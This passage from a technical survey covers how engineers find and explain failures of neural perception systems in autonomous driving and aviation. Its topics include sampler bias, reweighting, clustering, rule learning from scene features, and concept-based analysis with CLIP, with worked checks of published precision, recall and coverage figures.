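All these comparisons assume that the sampler did not use the results of earlier runs. An active sampler concentrates on places where it has already found failures, so the frequencies in the table partly reflect where it sampled. The cross-entropy search on TaxiNet started 79% of its simulations on one tenth of the runway, so a count of its failures by distance would greatly exaggerate that stretch's share of the failures.

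Saving the passing runs does not fully solve the problem, because an active sampler can link features that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a plane fails in 50% of runs at a runway crossing and 10% of runs elsewhere, whatever the time of day. The sampler happens to find its first failures at the crossing in the morning and stays near them:

| Place and time | Runs | Failures | Share of runs in normal operation |
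|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, morning | 700 | 350 | 5% |
| Crossing, afternoon | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Elsewhere, morning | 50 | 5 | 45% |
| Elsewhere, afternoon | 150 | 15 | 45% |

The time of day has no effect, but the morning runs were more often at the crossing. Overall, 355 of the 750 morning runs failed (47%), compared with 65 of the 250 afternoon runs (26%), which makes mornings look almost twice as dangerous.

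One fix is to use the active sampler only to find failures, then measure frequencies on a fresh sample drawn either uniformly or from the program that describes normal operation. This is simple and reliable, but it requires many samples when failures are rare. At squeezeDet's failure rate of 1%, an engineer needs about 10,000 new images to collect 100 failures.

The alternative is to reweight the runs that already exist. Each run *i* gets the weight

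*w*ᵢ = *p*(*s*ᵢ) / *q*(*s*ᵢ)

where *p* is the probability of the scene in normal operation and *q* is the probability with which the sampler chose it. The failure rate for a group of runs is the total weight of its failures divided by the total weight of all its runs.

In the example, a morning run at the crossing has a weight of 5% / 70% = 1/14, and one elsewhere has a weight of 45% / 5% = 9. The morning failure rate becomes (350/14 + 5 × 9) / (700/14 + 50 × 9) = 70/500 = 14%. The same calculation for the afternoon, with weights of 0.5 and 3, also gives 14%, so the false effect disappears.

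However, the corrected figure depends heavily on very few runs. Five failures elsewhere in the morning supply 45 of the 70 units of failure weight, and a sixth would have raised the estimate by almost 2 percentage points. Reweighting also gives no information about scenes the sampler never visited. It requires a record of *q* for every run, because a cross-entropy sampler keeps changing its distribution. Bayesian optimisation usually picks the most promising point instead of drawing one at random, so there may be no *q* to record, and a fresh sample is the better choice.

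Engineers should check which type of sampler they have used. The 2019 VerifAI paper by Dreossi and colleagues lists simulated annealing as a passive sampler, but VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists it as active. Treating it as active is safer, since it normally uses each score to select the next sample. A Scenic program can also use another of VerifAI's samplers for selected features, so a table may contain some columns from an active sampler and others that Scenic drew at random.

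### Separating different types of failure

Averages and principal components describe all the failures together, which is misleading if there are several types. For example, TaxiNet failed at the crossing and also in clear afternoon light. The average of those failures is a location and time of day at which the plane might perform well.

Clustering can separate different types of failure. The user of k-means chooses the number of groups in advance. The algorithm places that many centres in the feature space, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned failures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It always returns the number of groups requested, even if all the failures are of one type. DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, joins failures that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. It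 can find groups of any shape, but the result depends on the radius.

Both algorithms need a distance between scenes, which is awkward when some features are unordered. Dreossi and colleagues define one that they use to keep their counterexamples diverse, and it could also serve for density-based clustering:

d = (number of differences in background and car models) + (Euclidean distance between the ordered features)

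In their example, moving a car from *x* = 0.50 and *z* = 0.41 to *x* = 0.20 and *z* = 0.80 gives a distance of 0.48, while changing the background and one car model gives 2.0. Clusters based on this distance would mostly reflect shared backgrounds and car models, and a pattern that depended on position could be split among many clusters. Two forest backgrounds are also as far apart as a forest and a tunnel. An engineer can fix this by replacing the background ID with "environment" or by weighting the features differently, but each choice changes the clusters.

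There is little evidence about how well clusters of scene features match distinct faults in perception systems. In chip design, *Clustering and Classification of UVM Test Failures Using Machine Learning Techniques* compared clustering algorithms on failed tests, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement with a reference grouping. K-means scored 0.505 and DBSCAN 0.568, rising to 0.543 and 0.593 when the features were first reduced with principal component analysis. These scores don't carry over to road scenes, which have different features, but they give some reason to treat clusters as a rough sorting of the failures.

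A cluster also needs the same base-rate check as any other pattern. If a sampler draws most of its scenes from one region, failures will cluster there even when the region is no riskier than the rest. An engineer can draw new scenes from inside and outside the cluster and compare their failure rates. If the rate inside is clearly higher, it's worth looking at a few of the images together, as the TaxiNet researchers did before they noticed the shadow.

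When nobody has recorded scene features, engineers can instead cluster the failing images, as *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) does.

### What VerifAI offers

Dreossi and colleagues distribute VerifAI as a Python package, currently version 2.1.1. Torfah and colleagues describe a single "trace table" that holds the results of every test, which is better for the calculations above than separate tables for failing and passing runs.

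The worked example in VerifAI's tutorial repeats the car-detection study and offers three ways to use the error table to generate images for retraining the network. The user can pick rows at random, pick the *k* rows most similar to one another (four in the example), or run a principal component analysis, which gives a "pivot" and two components. Picking the most similar rows yields one tight group of failures but does not divide the whole table into types.

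The example doesn't compute a ratio of failure rates, correct for active samplers or do any clustering, so an engineer has to do these steps in other software. The pivot and components also don't show when the system fails. To find a condition such as "clear sky and after 2 pm", the engineer needs an algorithm that learns rules from the failing and passing runs.

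## Can the failing conditions be written as rules?

A rule lists conditions on named features, such as "clear sky and after 2 pm", and predicts failure in most scenes that meet all of them. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2020), Kim, Gopinath and colleagues learned such rules for the car detector squeezeDet and wrote them back into Scenic programs that generate new failures. They tested the detector on single images and did not use its output to drive a car, so a failure here is a wrong detection, not a crash.

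### From labelled images to a new Scenic program

Let *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ be the ranges of the semantic features. The task is to choose a part *d*ᵢ of each range so as to maximise

P( the detector is wrong | *f*₁ ∈ *d*₁, …, *f*ₙ ∈ *d*ₙ )

This formula favours tiny regions. A region that contains one failing scene and nothing else has a probability of 1, although an engineer can learn nothing from it about other scenes.

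Kim and colleagues draw scenes from a Scenic program and render them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which also supplies the true position of every car. They run squeezeDet on the images and label each result correct or incorrect. They then give each image's feature values and label to a learning algorithm, which produces rules. They add the best rule to the Scenic program as a constraint, generate new images and count how many fail.

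The label depends on the F1 score, which combines missed cars and false alarms. A reported box counts as a true positive (TP) if the area it shares with a car's true box is more than half the area that the two boxes cover together. With FP for false alarms and FN for missed cars,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An image is correct if its score is above 0.8. What this means in practice depends on the number of cars:

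| Cars in the scene | F1 if the detector misses one car | F1 if it finds all cars and reports one extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In a scene with four cars, the detector can miss one and still pass, even if that car is cutting in ahead. The rules learned from these labels therefore leave out some of the most dangerous errors. The score also doesn't show which kind of error occurred. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for people from the air, recommends reporting precision and recall separately for each condition, because glare causes false alarms as well as missed people.

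### Decision trees

A decision tree splits the rows in two by a condition on one feature, then splits each part again, so that the parts become more uniform. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) includes a small tree from simulated tests of an emergency-braking system. Of 1,200 scenarios, 21% were critical, meaning that the car hit a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

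| Condition added | Scenarios left | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21% |
| Curve with a radius of 10 to 40 m | 564 | 41% |
| Pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more | 412 | 51% |
| Pedestrian's direction below 218.6° | 230 | 69% |

The path from the top of the tree to the last row is a rule with three conditions.

To choose a split, the algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the one that leaves the least mixture. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of critical scenarios. It is 0.33 for the full set. On the roads that the first split sets aside, only 2% of 636 scenarios were critical, so the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by size, is

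(564/1,200) × 0.48 + (636/1,200) × 0.04 = 0.25

The algorithm never looks ahead, so it can miss two features that matter only in combination.

A tree's rule can also contain conditions that have nothing to do with failure. In one scenario, Kim and colleagues obtained a failure rule for scenes after 7:30 am, in any weather except "neutral", with the nearer car less than 11.3 metres away. The best rule for correct detections has the same time and weather conditions, but requires a distance of at least 11.3 metres and one of eight car models. Distance separates the two rules, and the time and weather conditions only show which branch of the tree they share.

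### Anchors and the random forest

An anchor is a rule built around a single example, in this case a failing scene. The algorithm looks for a few of the scene's feature values that, with high probability, keep the answer the same when everything else varies. In an invented example, if the failing scene has a red van 7 metres away at noon in the rain, the algorithm might find that "van" and "within 8 metres" are enough, whatever the colour, hour and weather.

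The anchor algorithm tests each candidate rule on many new scenes, each labeled by whether the detector is right. If the algorithm worked directly on the detector's input, the rules would be about pixels. Varying the scene features instead and rendering every new scene would have been very slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from the scene features whether the detector would be right. The anchor algorithm then used the forest's predictions as the labels.

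This makes the forest a surrogate model. The algorithm's guarantee of high precision applies to the forest's predictions, so a rule can be nearly perfect for the forest and wrong for the detector. Finding such a mistake requires running new images through squeezeDet.

### Patterns inside the network

Kim and colleagues also tried a white-box version, which uses information from inside the detector. They recorded which neurons in one intermediate layer of squeezeDet were on for each image, and trained a decision tree to predict from that record whether the detection was correct. A path through this tree is an activation pattern, such as "neuron 12 on, neuron 40 off".

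An engineer can't interpret such a pattern, so the researchers used it only to divide the labels. They split the incorrect images into those that matched the pattern most associated with errors and those that didn't, and did the same for the correct images. The rule learners then worked on the scene features as before, but with four labels instead of two. The researchers hoped that images with the same pattern would have more in common, making rules easier to find.

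### Results in four scenarios

The researchers wrote four Scenic programs. In the first, a car crosses a traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. In the second, one car partly hides another at a junction. In the third, three cars merge into the lane with a low sun ahead, and in the fourth, which has four cars, one cuts in while another drifts over the centre line. Each program supplied 950 images for learning rules and 950 for testing them. To evaluate the failure rules, the researchers generated 500 new images from each refined program. The table gives the share of images with incorrect detections:

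| Program | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| With rule from black-box tree | 70.3% | 41.8% | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| With rule from white-box tree | 73.0% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 9.9% |
| With rule from black-box anchors | 87.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% | 57.3% |
| With rule from white-box anchors | 67.4% | 42.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

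Black-box anchors raised the failure rate by an average of 48 percentage points in scenarios 1, 3 and 4. This result comes from running new images through the real detector, so the increase can't come from errors in the random forest or from rules that fit only the training images.

The white-box rules for predicting failures were usually worse than the black-box ones. In each of scenarios 3 and 4, one white-box program failed slightly less often than the original program, by a margin that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak activation patterns found for errors, which had a support of at most 27.6%, compared with between 51% and 82% for correct detections. For rules that predict correct detections, white-box information produced the best result in every scenario. In scenario 1, the share of correct detections rose from 65.3% to 89.4%, compared with 84.3%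 for the best black-box rule. In the other three scenarios, the advantage over the best black-box rule was about one percentage point.

The best failure rule in scenario 1 is short:

x ≤ −200.76 and distance ≤ 8.84 m and model = Pranger

The original program placed the other car between 5 and 20 metres away. The refined program lowers the upper limit to 8.84 metres, always makes that car a Pranger, and limits its position on the game's map. The map condition adds little because it nearly repeats the distance condition. The camera is at x = −209.09, which puts the map limit 8.33 metres from the camera along the x-axis. The map condition also has no meaning elsewhere on the map.

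Kim and colleagues explain in a supplement that they could not extract lane positions from the game, so they had to describe scenes using coordinates and the positions of other cars. They also fixed the camera's position and direction in each scenario, so none of the rules shows how the detector behaves from other viewpoints.

Scenario 2 improved least, from 27.7% to 44.9% at best. Kim and colleagues suspect the cause was unrequested pedestrians that the game placed near the camera and the detector often mistook for cars. This is plausible because, with two cars in the scene, a single false alarm lowers F1 to 0.8, so an image can be labelled a failure even if the detector found both cars. The feature table had no column for pedestrians, so failures that depended on them would have looked random in the data, whatever learner was used. However, the researchers don't report how many of the failing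 images contained a pedestrian.

### How few failures the rules describe

Precision is the share of the scenes meeting a rule that fail. Recall is the share of all failures that the rule includes, and coverage is the share of all scenes that meet it. The three are connected:

recall = precision × coverage / overall failure rate

In scenario 1, about 347 of every 1,000 scenes fail. The program chooses among 14 car models with equal probability, so about 71 of the 1,000 scenes contain a Pranger. Even if all 71 met the rule's other conditions, 87.2% of them, or about 62, would fail. The rule's recall is therefore at most 62/347, or about 18%. The true figure must be lower, because many Prangers will be more than 8.84 metres away.

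The same calculation gives much lower figures for the best rules in two other scenarios:

| Scenario | Conditions that limit coverage | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One car model of 14 | At most 7% | 87.2% | At most 18% |
| 3 | One weather type of 14, before 8 am, little red in one car's colour | At most 0.4% | 83.4% | At most 1% |
| 4 | Three car models, three ranges of colour | About 0.0006% | 57.3% | About 0.003% |

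Only about one scene in 180,000 meets the rule for scenario 4. The 950 training images probably contained just one that met it, the failing image from which the anchor was built. Failures were still more than five times as common in scenes that met the rule as in scenes from the original program, so the rule describes a weakness in the detector. But fixing that weakness would eliminate very few of the failures in scenario 4.

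Kim and colleagues acknowledge that recall was very low for the failure rules, and zero in some cases. Yet they list "feature space coverage" of 0.692, 0.956, 0.898 and 0.871 for the best failure rules. These values can't be shares of scenes. If the first rule covered 69.2% of scenes and 87.2% of those failed, at least 60% of all scenes would fail, but only 34.7% did.

Kim and colleagues don't print the formula for these values, but each may be the fraction of a feature's range that the rule leaves open, averaged over all the features. The rule for scenario 4 restricts six features. If the table had 38 columns (the time, the weather and nine for each car), the average would be 0.87, which agrees with the published 0.871. If this guess is right, the value is high because the rule doesn't mention most of the columns.

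Part of the problem is that the researchers chose the rule with the highest precision and used coverage only to break ties. In scenario 3, for example, the chosen rule for correct detections had a precision of 79.4%, and its F1 score implies a recall of about 8%. A rule from the white-box tree had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of about 49%. Most engineers would give up 0.6 percentage points of precision for six times the recall, particularly as the chosen rule's precision was estimated from only about 60 test images.

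An engineer who wants to find most of the failures may do better to take a rule for correct detections and look at the scenes that don't meet it. In scenario 1, the black-box tree's rule for correct detections had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of about 63%. About half of all scenes don't meet this rule. By calculation, 53% of those scenes fail, and they include about 78% of all failures. Not meeting the rule is therefore a good sign that the detector shouldn't be trusted, although it doesn't describe any single defect well.

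### Alternating between testing and learning

Kim and colleagues learned their rules from a fixed set of random scenes, which may contain few failures. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues instead used each tree to decide where to test next. They tested a braking system that uses a camera to identify pedestrians, in scenarios with nine variables, including the weather, the shape of the road, and the speeds of the car and pedestrian.

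Their algorithm simulates an initial set of scenarios, builds a decision tree and picks the leaves in which more than half of the scenarios are critical. Within each of these regions, a genetic search combines and slightly alters the worst scenarios so far to produce new ones. The algorithm then builds a new tree from all the results and repeats the process. Each simulation took about 1.2 minutes, and a 24-hour run produced five to seven trees.

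Over 15 runs, this method found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for the genetic search alone. The regions also became more specific. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measure a region by multiplying, over all the variables, the share of each range that it keeps:

size = ∏ (part of the range kept / full range)

If the variables are uniform and independent, this is the rule's coverage. Average coverage fell from 17.2% for the first trees to 3.5% for the last, while recall, the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly, rose from 50% to 89%.

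That rise is hard to interpret because the researchers tested the trees on the same scenarios they used to build them. The search also kept adding scenarios in regions the previous tree had marked as critical, so the share of critical scenarios in those regions would tend to grow even if the trees got no better. An active sampler like this one does not draw scenes at random, so the 83% of critical scenarios in one leaf is not the failure rate for ordinary scenes of that type. The researchers report no fresh random sample that would measure that rate.

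These rules also describe a different failure from a missed detection, because the researchers counted a scenario as critical only if the system had identified the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit them. One rule specifies tight curves, a car faster than about 36 km/h and a pedestrian slower than 6.1 km/h. Engineers at IEE, the company that supplied the case study, found this reasonable, since a pedestrian on a curve enters the camera's view late. They suggested using a camera with a wider view or adding a second camera.

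A missing rule also led the researchers to an error in the sensor's output. They had expected curved roads to appear in the critical regions, but in early results they did not. The error had caused some collisions to be labeled "non-critical".

Much higher recall is possible in systems without a camera. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learned rules for control and network systems with an average precision of 72% and recall of 88%. They generated extra tests to balance passing and failing inputs, and used fast surrogate models to predict many of the test results. The test inputs act directly on these systems rather than through an image, which probably makes the failures more regular.

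One such rule predicts that an autopilot will fail to reach its altitude if the pilot points the nose steeply down and leaves the throttle near zero for 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, no plane could climb under those conditions. The rule is accurate, but it describes invalid tests, which engineers should exclude before they look for defects.

Rules can also describe when an updated system behaves differently from the original. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) does this for a driving system using RuleFit, which takes candidate rules from many decision trees and gives each a weight.

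### Recent attempts on real images

Outside a simulator, nobody has a full list of the features behind each image. A method called SEDE uses a simulator to recover rules from real images, but engineers can also use whatever descriptions a dataset contains. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) did this for YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, with photographs from a large driving dataset. Their features were weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast.

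They learned fuzzy rules, which have no sharp limits. Each rule has a typical scene *p*, and a new scene *o* belongs to it to the degree

μ(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖² / σ²)

The degree is 1 for the typical scene and falls to one half at a distance of σ. The method found ten rules, two of which predict unreliable detection. One covers dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other covers certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues turned these rules into a readable specification of where the detector may operate. Engineers can also write such limits by hand before any testing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a runway detector that may be used only in clear daylight, with the runway fully visible and the aircraft within set ranges of position and angle.

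The learned rules are easy to read but predict poorly. Salvi and colleagues tested them on new images from the approved conditions, as a monitor that warns of missed objects. Their figures translate into precision and recall as follows:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 46% | 51% |
| Decision tree | 48% | 47% |
| Fuzzy rules | 55% | 4% |

The decision tree was about as good as guessing. The fuzzy rules rarely gave a warning, so they caused few false alarms but caught almost none of the errors. By Salvi and colleagues' own figures, the detector missed at least one object in 40% to 47% of the images from the approved conditions, depending on which monitor's results are used for the calculation. This seems to contradict their argument that there was little left to catch because the detector is reliable in those conditions. Most of these misses were harmless by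 their definition, but the fuzzy monitor caught none of the roughly 0.5% of images in which the detector dangerously missed a stopped car. Weather and brightness are probably not enough to predict which objects a detector will miss, whereas Kim and colleagues had the model, colour and distance of every car.

More columns don't necessarily help, however. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that learns rules about activations directly, a development of the method behind the white-box experiments on squeezeDet. A rule has the form

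for every input *x*: σ(*F*ₗ(*x*)) ⇒ *P*(*F*(*x*))

where *F*ₗ(*x*) is the set of neuron values in layer *l*, σ is a list of conditions on them, and *P* is a property of the network's output. Because the rule is a precise statement about the network, a verifier can sometimes prove it. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the tool proved in 15 seconds that one rule always leads to the answer "5", for images and neuron values within the ranges seen in training. On test images, that rule had a precision of 100% and a recall of 78%. A rule for the same network's mistakes managed only 80% and 30%.

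The tool did much worse on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP to classify pictures of cars and trucks, and learned rules from 263,168 neuron values per image. The best rule for predicting errors used three neurons and had a precision of 100% on the training images, but on the test images its precision was 36% and its recall 8%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers, in which the rule flagged 11 images and four were errors. Since CLIP misclassified 33% of the test images, flagging 11 at random would have worked about as well. With hundreds of thousands of neuron values and only a few hundred training images, some combination of values will separate the training images perfectly by chance.

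## How are failures explained when only the images are available?

IEE, the sensor company whose braking system Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested, also develops cameras that watch the driver. One of its networks classifies pictures of an eye into eight gaze directions. The test set of real photographs includes the correct direction for each picture, but not the angle of the driver's head or of the light. An error table for the network's failures on these photographs would therefore have no columns describing the scene for a decision tree or an anchor algorithm to learn from.

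Engineers usually look through the failing images until someone notices what they have in common. That is manageable with 30 images, but the sets in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) contained between 506 and 5,371.

### Sorting failures by what the network relied on

Their method, HUDD, assumes that when two images fail for the same reason, the network relied on similar neurons in both. It measures this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed:

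relevance of *i* = Σ (contribution of *i* to *l* / all contributions to *l*) × relevance of *l*

The sum runs over every neuron *l* in the layer above. In a simple layer, the contribution is the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection, counting positive weights only. In an invented example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 receives contributions of 4 and 2 from two neurons, which then get relevances of 0.6 and 0.3.

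Each layer then has a heatmap, a grid of relevance values that can contain more than 43,000 numbers. Engineers often use the heatmap of the input pixels to explain a single image. HUDD uses the heatmaps of the internal layers instead, because these layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

HUDD measures the distance between two failing images as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two similar clusters. HUDD uses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting no longer makes them much tighter. According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), it repeats this process for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. In the 2020 experiments, this gave between 11 and 20 clusters. An engineer looks at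 some images from each cluster and tries to name what they have in common.

Clustering can reveal a rare problem that average accuracy hides. IEE generates some of its eye pictures with a simulator that turns the head to random angles, and few of these show the head turned as far as possible, with one eye barely visible. A network could fail on most of those few pictures and still have a high average accuracy. If the failures form their own cluster, an engineer will see them.

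Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks and report that it identified all the distinct root causes of the networks' errors. These included gaps in the training data and incomplete class definitions, such as a set of eight gaze directions that leaves out straight ahead. But they define a root cause as something whose removal reduces the defect, and clustering alone can't test this because it doesn't remove anything. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) say more cautiously in *HUDD* that images in a cluster are intended to share a cause.

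HUDD also clusters only the failing images, so its clusters need the same base-rate check as clusters of scene features. An engineer can do this check by looking at an equal number of images that the network got right.

SAFE, the method in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, doesn't need access to the failing network. It uses a second network, trained on a large collection of general photographs, to extract features from each image, then groups the images by these features with a density-based clustering algorithm. Each cluster therefore contains images with similar features, even if the failing network processed them differently. Two pictures of the same driver might end up together although the network failed on one because of a shadow and on the other because of a turned head.

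Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem, which they call slice discovery. A slice is a set of images that share a property and on which a model does much worse than average. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents images with a model trained on pictures and text together, so it can also propose a phrase that describes each slice. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) adds a person who steers the search for more failures in rounds. Slice discovery has an advantage over HUDD because it also uses the correct predictions, which are needed to establish that a model does worse than average on a slice. Researchers have also tested whether people can recognise what the images in a slice have in common.

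### Retraining without understanding the clusters

HUDD can use the clusters to choose new training images. Engineers often have more unlabelled photographs than they can label, so HUDD selects the ones whose heatmaps are closest to a failure cluster. People label only those, and the network continues training from its existing weights. If too few images are selected, the engineers repeat some of them.

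The largest improvement among the six networks was 30.24 percentage points of accuracy. A network trained mostly on simulated images is likely to improve when it is trained on more real ones, however they are chosen, so that figure alone is weak evidence for HUDD. HUDD's selection also beat the other methods in the comparison, which is better evidence.

This works without anyone naming the clusters. The gain is therefore evidence that HUDD finds useful images, but not that any engineer's explanation of why the network fails on them is correct.

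### Recovering simulator settings from photographs

Even with good clusters, an engineer may see that every face in a cluster is turned to the left but not notice that the light also comes from one side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) give this example of a weakness in their earlier method in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*. Their newer method, SEDE, uses a simulator to describe what the images in a cluster have in common.

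A simulated face comes from a list of settings, such as the rotation of the head and the direction of the light. SEDE takes a cluster of failing photographs from HUDD and searches for settings that produce images belonging to the same cluster. It runs three searches, all of them genetic algorithms. The findings in this table are invented:

| What the search looks for | What it might find |
|---|---|
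| Images that belong to the cluster and differ from one another as much as possible | Heads turned at least 50°, any light, any eye colour |
| Images that belong to the cluster and that the network gets wrong | Heads turned more than 60°, light above 45° |
| Similar images that the network gets right | Heads turned more than 60°, light below 45° |

The first search has to produce varied images because a genetic algorithm can get stuck altering one successful candidate. Every image may then show a blue-eyed person with the head turned 45 degrees, and blue eyes will seem to contribute to the failures. The third search finds images that are similar to those in a cluster of failures but don't fail.

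A rule-learning algorithm called PART then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. In this example, it could return

head rotation > 60° and light angle > 45°

An engineer can use the expression to estimate how often drivers will meet the problem, which risk assessments require. As an invented example, if drivers turn their heads that far 2% of the time and the light is above 45 degrees 30% of the time, both conditions hold 0.6% of the time, provided they are independent.

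Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on three case studies from IEE, which involved classifying head position and locating facial landmarks. The expressions described conditions under which accuracy dropped by up to 80%. Retraining on simulated images that matched the expressions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. This gain can't be compared directly with HUDD's 30.24, because both are best cases from different sets of networks.

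The network may treat simulated images like the photographs but fail on them for a different reason. SEDE also assumes that all the photographs in a cluster share a cause, so a mixed cluster could give a misleading expression. It can describe a failure only with the simulator's settings. If the real cause is a smear on the lens and the simulator has no smears, the search will return the closest thing it can produce, perhaps a shadow. An expression can be checked by photographing people with their heads and the light at the angles it specifies, and seeing whether the network fails more often on those pictures than on others.

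### Comparing a network's features with words

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, can supply the words for an explanation even where no simulator exists. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses it to examine ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes such as truck, ship and dog. The paper treats the classifier as an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding (here, a list of 512 numbers), followed by a head, which turns the embedding into a class.

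CLIP also produces embeddings, and it puts images and text in the same space, so a picture of a truck lies close to the words "a photo of a truck". ResNet18's embeddings mean nothing to CLIP until somebody translates them. With *e*(*x*) for ResNet18's embedding of image *x* and *c*(*x*) for CLIP's, the researchers fitted a matrix *M* and a vector *d* that

minimise the average of ‖*M* *e*(*x*) + *d* − *c*(*x*)‖²

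over about 21,000 training images. On test images, the translation accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

To represent a concept such as "metallic", they averaged CLIP's embeddings of several captions about metallic objects. They could then ask which of two concepts a translated embedding resembles more. The statement

wheels > ears

is true for an image if its translated embedding has a higher cosine similarity to "wheels" than to "ears". Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.19 (invented) satisfies the statement.

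The dataset's developers chose 18 concepts. Six are typical of trucks and 12 are not, which gives 72 comparisons that should hold for a truck. Most held for a large share of the truck images. The exceptions were comparisons involving "text", which often failed even with CLIP's own embeddings, so the problem seems to be how CLIP represents that concept, not ResNet18.

Engineers can also write specifications with these comparisons, for example

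predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

and have a solver look for a counterexample. The head is a single linear layer and the comparison reduces to a linear inequality, so each check takes a few seconds at most. The solver never has to deal with pixels or with the encoder.

The solver needs a defined set of embeddings to search. Mangal and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers over all images classified as trucks, and allowed any combination of values within those ranges. The solver found violations, which became smaller when the ranges came only from correctly classified trucks, and smaller again when the researchers divided the trucks into 11 groups with similar neuron patterns. Every specification held in two of the groups, but each of those two contained only one valid embedding. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

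As in the Audi study, a counterexample here is a set of internal values, and there may be no image that produces it. The researchers often found that violations came from meaningless combinations of values within the ranges, not from a fault in the classifier. Making the comparisons on real misclassified images is more useful for explaining failures.

### Was the encoder wrong, or the head?

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, did this with the same classifier, which misclassified 163 test images. They kept the 145 that CLIP classified correctly from the photograph, then had CLIP label each one again from ResNet18's translated embedding. If the second label was also correct, the embedding seemed to contain the right information, so they attributed the error to the head (84 images). If it was wrong, they attributed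 the error to the encoder (61 images).

Hu and colleagues' method depends on the translation. In an earlier example from Mangal and colleagues, ResNet18 classified a ship as a frog. CLIP classified the photograph as a ship but the translated embedding as a frog, which Mangal and colleagues presented as evidence that the translation was imperfect. Hu and colleagues' method would count the same pattern as an encoder error. That interpretation is probably right here, because a faulty translation would produce "frog" only by coincidence. The same pattern occurred with a plane that ResNet18 classified as a ship, but two hand-picked examples can't show how many of the 61 errors are of this type.

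To test the method, the researchers damaged the network in known places by randomising the weights of a few neurons:

| Damaged part | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| The head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of layers in the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method was right about 91% of the errors in the first test and 98% in the second. In the third, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head, although the damage was in the encoder. Ordinary misclassifications probably come from something more like the third fault than the first, so an engineer should be careful about the 84 that were attributed to the head.

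To show what went wrong, Hu and colleagues compared how often the statement for each pair of concepts held for misclassified trucks and for correctly classified ones. For encoder errors, the frequencies of ten relevant statements differed by 0.25 to 0.45. Most of these statements involved wheels or text, and the researchers suggest that the model has trouble with images containing them. This group had only eight trucks, so a difference of 0.25 amounts to two images. Among the 324 statements compared, some would differ by that much by chance. CLIP's weakness with "text" may explain several of the other differences.

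The paper also uses the concept comparisons to warn of misclassifications while the network is running. Its introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but in its results the monitor caught 16.3% of misclassified images overall and raised no warning for 95.1% of correctly classified ones. The share caught in each class ranges from 50% to 100%, and no average of those figures can be 16.3%. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the 80% claim is not a good reason to rely on the monitor.

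### Generating images from a written requirement

A photograph can also be the starting point for new test images. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, begin with a requirement such as:

If a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate.

The condition before "then" is the precondition, and the condition after it is the postcondition. The requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia traffic law it is based on, which also forbids following at somewhat longer distances, so anything that violates the requirement also violates the law.

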